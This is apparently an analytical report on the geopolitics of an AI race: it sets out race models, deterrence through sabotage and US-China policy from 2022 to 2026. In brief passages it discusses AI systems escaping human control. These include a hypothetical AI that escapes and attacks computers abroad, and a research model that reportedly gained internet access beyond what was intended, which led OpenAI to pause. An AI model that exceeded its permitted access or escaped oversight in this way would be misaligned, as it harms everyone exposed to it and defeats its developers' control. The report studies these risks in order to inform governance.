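*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the first mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

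A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut costs it *x*. The gain and the cost balance when

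*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The next table applies the formulas to other cases, keeping μ at 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
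|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Additional rivals usually raise the danger, because a team that is unlikely to win with its precautions in place has less to lose by dropping them. Information about capabilities also raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2.

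This is weaker evidence against monitoring, the institutionalists' main remedy, than it seems, because the teams in the model have no agreement to keep. They learn how capable their rivals are, whereas Keohane's governments learn whether others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such an agreement would need.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about speed and openness in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection. Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can do most tasks as well as people. Brundage thinks companies already behave like the teams in the race model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished AI model for many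 months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. Kreps thinks the worst danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so she prefers faster and more visible progress. Like Jervis, she worries about war through miscalculation, which the race model leaves out because its teams can't attack each other. Both could be right, in which case more information about rivals would make war less likely and accidents more likely.

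Enmity, *e*, brings relative gains into the model. When a rival builds a safe AI, there is no disaster, and the AI may cure the loser's diseases as well as the winner's, so the loser is worse off only because somebody else won. If *e* is zero, every team takes complete precautions, however many teams there are. A realist could defend a high *e* as Powell defended concern for relative gains, by arguing that the winner might use its AI against the loser. But the model does not distinguish between a government that fears domination and one that simply wants to be ahead. Limits on how the winner could use its AI would reassure only the first.

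Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be, because it is the harm from losing divided by the harm from a disaster. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1. If there are two such teams and their capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when enmity is 1.

### The case for getting there first

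Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI and global hegemony. Mearsheimer holds that certain obstacles keep any state from dominating the whole world. If AI removed them, great powers would, by his reasoning, have a motive to try. If the winner turned anarchy into hierarchy, the losers could not expect other states to restore the balance later, so coming second would be much worse than in an ordinary arms race.

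Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His central premise was that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He concluded that the United States and its allies had to get it before China did. He also argued that a large lead would make superintelligence safer, because the leader could "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on alignment. He thought the United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

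The race model supports part of this argument. When capabilities are public, a leader with a lead of 0.8 takes four times the precautions of one with a lead of 0.2. But the model assigns leads by chance, while a country has to hurry to gain one, and its rival can hurry too.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires several things to go right in turn. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would still have to care about safety after winning. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly might help a dictator take power in the United States.

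### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner about what a country could gain from superintelligence, but they expect rivals to stop any country from gaining it. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The three start from the realist idea of anarchy, and their reasoning is close to defensive realism. They argue that "in an international system with no central authority", states build up their strength because they have to, not necessarily because they want to dominate, and try to preserve their power relative to others.

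They then argue that a state can't tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and because every state knows this, none will dare to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

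Sabotage could begin with spying and with insiders or hackers who secretly spoil a training run so that the finished AI falls short of its developers' expectations. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against unrelated targets. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

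Hendrycks and colleagues reject two alternatives on realist grounds. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armies want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect an American crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to fail because satellites would reveal it and China would respond. They also think that fear of losing distorts officials' judgement about accidents. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

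The threat of sabotage takes the place of a world government, but rivals would have to manage it carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let others inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres. A fortified data centre looks defensive, like the missile shield in Jervis's example, but its owner could use it to pursue dominance without fear of interference.

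A weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, while a saboteur has to act beforehand, on an estimate of how far a research project has got. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 response to the proposal *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that covert attacks are difficult to deter by threatening punishment because a government may not know who carried them out.

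If an air strike would cut the chance of a rival's dominance from 30 to 10 per cent, but carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, leaders who thought the two outcomes equally bad would have reason to strike. They would not if they put the original chance of dominance at only 3 per cent. Threats of sabotage are therefore credible only if leaders believe that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. But leaders who believe this also have the strongest motive to build it in secret, and to attack early instead of relying on threats. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

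### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons, since a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is very dangerous to invade. Hendrycks and colleagues list some ways it might do so, including sensors that reveal submarines, software that locates mobile missile launchers, and a missile shield.

Fearon argues that none of these is likely to work well enough. An attacker would need to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If a country has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent each, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four. The defender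 can make the task harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random.

Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect an attacker from nuclear weapons, because they can arrive by other routes. A threatened country could smuggle them into the attacker's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, or send them by underwater drone. Russia has already developed a nuclear torpedo of this kind, apparently partly because it was concerned about American missile defences.

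Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more may win. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that used AI to become far richer than its rivals still could not conquer the nuclear-armed ones.

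If this is right, a nuclear power that came second in an AI race would be worse off but would keep its independence. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological weapons and spread distrust. His argument doesn't cover AIs that act on their own against everyone, and he says he has no considered view on them.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a reason to be cautious about any confident forecast, including Aschenbrenner's. Fearon answers that if we can assume a superintelligence could do anything physics allows, we should want to stop everyone, including our own side, from building it, because no safeguards could make any government trustworthy with it.

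The danger could still be serious if leaders are wrong about the technology because, as Mueller points out, they act on what they believe an AI can do. A government could misjudge the advantage of attack, as Europe's leaders did before 1914. If it wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless, it might feel it had to act while they still worked.

### Realist premises, opposite conclusion

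Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the argument for racing and try to show that those premises count against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this, act rationally and put survival first. They call this defensive realism. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too suddenly for rivals to catch up and could neutralise nuclear weapons.

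Under those assumptions, an American project would give China good reason to attack before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for work on safety.

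The same assumptions imply that losing control of the AI would be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would also be a deadly threat to its makers, and a very sudden improvement would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy that the AI was meant to defend.

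These dangers are not enough to stop a race by themselves, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. But it would do better to hold back if it could be sure that China's chance was below 10 per cent, so a treaty with inspections wouldn't need to be perfect.

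Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, both sides get 10 points if they cooperate and 1 if they race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other side did, but their text describes the game correctly.) Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the other side is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate, far below the two-thirds threshold in the stag hunt at the start of this report.

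That low figure assumes that a state that holds back while its rival races loses only one point more than it would in a race. If superintelligence really were decisive, that state could lose its independence. Changing its payoff from 0 to −20 raises the trust needed to 72 per cent. The assumption that superintelligence is decisive makes mutual restraint attractive, but it also makes misplaced trust very dangerous, so much depends on whether inspectors could catch cheating in time.

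Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that states seldom agree to arms control because inspections that show whether a state is complying may also reveal secrets that would help its rival in a war. Katzke and Futerman think this would be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would be separate from the ordinary economy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are often identical. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and adopt common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

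Current projects are closer to Vaynman and Volpe's description. As Hendrycks and colleagues observe, large corporations are already financing several attempts to build superintelligence. Anyone inspecting one of these projects would also see the company's commercial products. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to split training between many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

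### How the risk of losing control changes the game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when pausing would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. Losing control harms both states by an amount *C*, measured on the same scale.

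Suppose the two states are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent in the version of the model where speed matters most. The following table gives a state's average payoff for three values of *C*.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
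| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and each should do what it expects the other to do. Above about 8.9, pausing is better whatever the other state does, because the danger a state adds by joining the race outweighs the influence it gains. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

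In an ordinary arms race, a state's weapons harm its rivals. An AI that escapes control also harms the state that built it, so a state can fear winning the race. This is the main reason an AI race might be easier to stop than the nuclear arms race, and it applies even to governments that don't care about each other's welfare.

But a shared risk helps prevent a race only if both governments take it seriously. If China estimated *C* at 1 and the United States estimated it at 4, China would race, and the best American response would be to race too. A state that is less worried about the risk has much the same effect as a state that seeks power among states that seek security.

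A large lead can also cause trouble. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, since racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a leader that uses its lead to work on safety gives a desperate rival its best chance to catch up.

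The "moratorium" in the model is closer to a slowdown, because two states that pause still each have an even chance of eventually winning safely. A permanent ban would remove that chance, so they would have to fear losing control more to accept it, unless they valued the existing balance just as highly. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, citing open letters, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023, and polls in which most Americans said that AI threatened humanity. This is better evidence about scientists and the American public than about how leaders in Washington and Beijing would weigh a disaster against a defeat. Roussel and colleagues also note that presidents with four-year terms may not pursue their country's long-term interest.

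Rendall and colleagues argue against racing but do not use a formal model. They warn that a country that races might lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. They think a race would make war more likely in several ways. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear launches to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments would also struggle to judge the balance of power, because they cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which would give the powers another reason to fight over it.

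They add that the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of ten projects has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will make that mistake. An agreement between two governments would not remove this risk unless they could also restrain everyone else.

One proposal is for rival countries to share what they learn about alignment. This needs very little trust, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably may also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't improve a bomb.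 Governments would probably be more willing to share alignment research that is less likely to improve weapons.

### Whether there is a race at all

The models describe what two states should do if they are racing, but several writers doubt that the United States and China are. One objection is to the term "arms race", which scholars such as Wallace use to mean that two rivals are increasing their military spending unusually fast. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military competition in AI did not fit this definition, but that belief in an arms race could still lead countries to cut corners on testing.

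The word "race" can mean several things. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre counted five separate AI races between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to build superintelligence from the general wish to stay ahead in technology, which in their view was still the dominant American policy in 2024. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as electricity did, the race has no finish line. A country that is a year behind is then at a disadvantage but hasn't lost, and the two countries will compete again under much the same conditions. They would again be in a repeated game, in which Keohane's remedies work.

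Constructivists also object that people can create a race by talking about one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) examines the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than governments do and gain from policies that favour them. Defensive realists have similarly argued that domestic groups in earlier rivalries exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

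Rendall and colleagues find that China was not, at least in public, talking or behaving as if it was trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither China nor the United States had imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes, and the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. However, in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan is not the Chinese government's, but American officials could say the same of OpenAI's plans, and that might not reassure Chinese officials.

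In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American decision depends entirely on whether the United States thinks China's chance of building superintelligence is closer to 20 per cent or 5 per cent. If American companies and officials keep repeating the higher number, the United States will race, and China will then have its own reason to race. Wendt's ego and alter become enemies in the same way, each making a first move out of fear.

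This objection is strongest while China's intentions remain unsettled. It doesn't show that the fear is groundless, since a government planning to win a race would also have reason to say little about it. The objection also wouldn't help much once both countries had committed to racing, because each could then point to the other's data centres. A realist could add that Americans may have believed the story so readily partly because the United States and China were already rivals over trade, Taiwan and military power. Many Americans would then have expected the worst of China whatever the companies told them.

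## What governments and companies have done about AI competition, 2022 to 2026

Governments and companies have competed over advanced AI long enough for their conduct to offer some evidence about the three theories. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) divides explanations of international AI rules into power, interests, ideas, and the influence of companies and other non-state groups. The first three correspond roughly to realism, liberal institutionalism and constructivism. The predictions below are specific enough that events could prove them wrong.

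| Conduct | Realists expect | Institutionalists expect | Constructivists expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly restraint | No leading power slows down while a rival could overtake it | Rivals slow down together once each can check on the other | Leaders slow down when they come to see AI or a rival differently, even without checks |
| Export controls | The leader denies rivals key technology, more strictly as its military value grows, and accepts the lost sales | Rivals trade concessions, and keep to them while each can punish the other | What a country can buy depends more on its relationship with the supplier than on its strength |
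| Treaties with checks | None that limit the strongest powers in ways that matter | Small agreements on shared dangers, which gain inspections over time | Agreement only after the parties share a view of the danger |
| Rhetoric and identity | Warmer words leave conduct unchanged | Regular meetings matter more than warm words | Leaders describe a rival or a danger differently first, and act differently afterwards |

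Nobody wrote these predictions down in 2022, and deriving them from the theories takes some interpretation. A correct prediction is therefore weaker evidence for a theory than a forecast made in advance would be.

### American controls on chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The first Trump administration restricted China's access mainly by blacklisting particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration restricted whole classes of chips and the machines that make them, and negotiated similar limits with Japan and the Netherlands. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the main changes since 2022, and AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the latest rule.

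| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Limits on advanced AI chips and chip-making machines | Tighter |
| 2023 | Limits extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more Chinese entities blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
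| Spring 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20 chip and for chip-design software | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Software requirement dropped | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15 per cent of proceeds going to the US government | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the better H200 chip, with a 25 per cent tariff | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips going to five countries, and for overseas data centres that supply much computing power to Chinese firms | Tighter |

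Nvidia responded to US export limits by designing chips that fell just below them. After the 2022 controls, it cut the speed at which its best chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It sold one of these slower chips in China as the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model. When the US government restricted the H800 as well, Nvidia designed the H20.

Until January 2025, American policy closely matched the realist prediction. Both countries gain from a chip sale, and the United States gave up its own gain to deny China one it thought was more important. Later policy fits realism less well. AI was no less useful to armies in 2025, yet the government approved two chips for sale to China within five months, the second more capable than the first. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, which is also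 an argument about power. But if realists can explain both selling and refusing to sell, their theory doesn't predict which one a government will choose.

Side payments can settle a dispute over relative gains, but the fees don't work that way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the H200s travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the US government collects the 25 per cent fee when they arrive. Unless Nvidia raises its prices, the money moves from Nvidia to the US government and China gains as much as before. Even if China paid the fee, the chips would be just as useful to its army.

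The reversal of July 2025 fits the institutionalist prediction best. The United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. This tit for tat needed no treaty or inspectors, because the two governments expected to keep dealing with each other, and each would soon notice if the other stopped supplying and could then stop too. A realist can fairly add that China won the concession because it controlled a supply that American manufacturers could not easily replace.

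Constructivists can cite the Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 partner countries and limited how much computing power most others could buy. It grouped North Korea with China and Russia as countries that could expect to be refused such purchases. Strength alone can't explain that grouping, but Walt's version of realism, in which states respond to threats, can.

The Commerce Department decided in early 2025 not to enforce the rule but formally rescinded it only in November 2026. Between those dates, a Chinese company needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May. But it could rent computing power from someone else's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The November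 rule is meant to close this gap.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest should want every good chip it can get. The United States began to let China buy the H200, a much better chip than it had allowed before, and China's response is a rough test of whether the Chinese government thinks this way.

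The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January, but China bought very few. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in late February that Nvidia had sold none. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of "a paucity of orders" and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials had also raised security concerns about the H20 after the United States approved its sale.

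A hypothetical example shows what this choice implies about how long Beijing expects the competition to last. Suppose China could buy 100 units of computing power a year from abroad, or rely on its own factories, which would supply 50 units in the first year and 50% more each year after that. After two years, the factories would have supplied a total of 125 units, compared with 200 from imports. After four years, they would have supplied about 406, compared with 400. Self-reliance would therefore suit a government that expected a long competition, but not one that expected a decisive breakthrough within two years.

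Another possible explanation is that the strict conditions on the American licences put buyers off. China also had good reason to doubt that the supply would last, since the United States had changed its rules so often. This commitment problem could make even a government in a hurry prefer its own chips. Chinese companies, meanwhile, clearly wanted more computing power, since they rented it in south-east Asia.

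The Chinese government announced in 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its controls, that it wanted to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. American controls therefore did not create China's wish for self-reliance, but they may have strengthened it. Chinese experts say they did in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), though a state newspaper has an interest in telling Americans that their restrictions will backfire.

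The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are competing hard while their government prepares for a long contest. This differs from the story of a sprint to superintelligence that critics say American companies and officials have promoted. But by the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators were also talking about an AI race. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

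### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first such dialogue under Trump.

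On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators left chip controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

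An incident channel is the kind of small agreement that institutionalists expect. It requires little trust, because each government would want a warning if the other's AI escaped and began attacking computers abroad. But a government may prefer to hide an incident that would embarrass it or reveal what its models can do. If a serious incident happens in one month in ten and the government reports half of them, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that it hid one in a month without a report. The absence of a report is therefore somewhat reassuring, but only if the other government has some idea how often its rival reports incidents.

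The two governments have left most of the details open. Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

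Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Only the first promise would clearly cover a drone choosing one target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an army could remove the human approval step from a weapon's software between inspections. The agreement may also require little, since most commanders want to decide for themselves when to start a major operation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compared agreements that require little to a speed limit that nobody wanted to exceed.

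Realists can also point out that the United States did not loosen chip controls as relations improved. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions on 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Institutionalists predicted a modest agreement like the one the two governments reached. They also expect inspections to follow, and none have so far, but the incident channel is only a few months old, so it is too early to count this against them.

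### Summits, safety institutes and the United Nations

The wider agreements have the same weakness. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised not to develop or release models whose risks they could not keep within limits that each company would set for itself. No inspector checks whether they comply. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

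Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. An international network with ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Most members were American allies, and China was not included. The members compare testing methods and have tested models together, but none can demand to inspect another country's laboratories. The network has made it easier for friendly governments to cooperate, but it has done little about the rivalry between the United States and China, which most worries people who fear a race.

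There are many AI rules, but few are binding. Tallberg and colleagues cite an inventory of AI initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, 166 by international organisations and 154 by national authorities. Many of these are recommendations or principles. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding but lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

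Governments have moved slowly towards binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reported that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Realists expect strong military powers to resist limits on useful weapons, as the United States and Russia have done so far.

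Britain has proposed something closer to what institutionalists recommend. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No other government has signed it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which suggests that Britain, like a player in an assurance game, wants to know what others will do before restraining itself. A realist would note that Britain has less to lose from limits on the leading powers than those powers do.

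### Pauses and calls for pacing

Companies have gone further than governments, though not consistently. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. This is roughly how a team with close rivals behaves in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Critics took the decision as evidence that Anthropic was joining the race it warned about. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement's organisers cited the decision in November.

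Anthropic had decided not to promise to pause, but OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it did so after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had also announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning.

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no competitor ever stops alone, but they were short. If OpenAI had been three months ahead of its nearest rival, a stop of 11 days would have used up about an eighth of its lead. Like the states in Roussel and colleagues' model, OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, because an AI that escapes control can harm its maker. OpenAI resumed training after changing its safeguards, so its pause is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for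 a year.

Many people inside AI companies want someone to slow all the companies down together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as did Elon Musk.

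In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and letting the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

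The pauses and the calls for pacing are not direct evidence about realism, because firms under one government are not in anarchy. A government could fine any company that raced ahead, just as courts in Salib and Goldstein's proposal could make cheats pay damages. With such fines, competing companies would do better by holding back. Companies can therefore compete fiercely and still sincerely ask for a law that restrains them all.

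An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue. If Chinese companies were three months behind, the United States could lose its lead during a 90-day wait, but the wait would matter little if they were two years behind. When the gap is that small, the companies' problem becomes a problem between states. This may be why the employees asked for international tools as well as American action.

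### Changing words and different meanings

President Trump's statements about AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a government task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. In Shenzhen on 19 November he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

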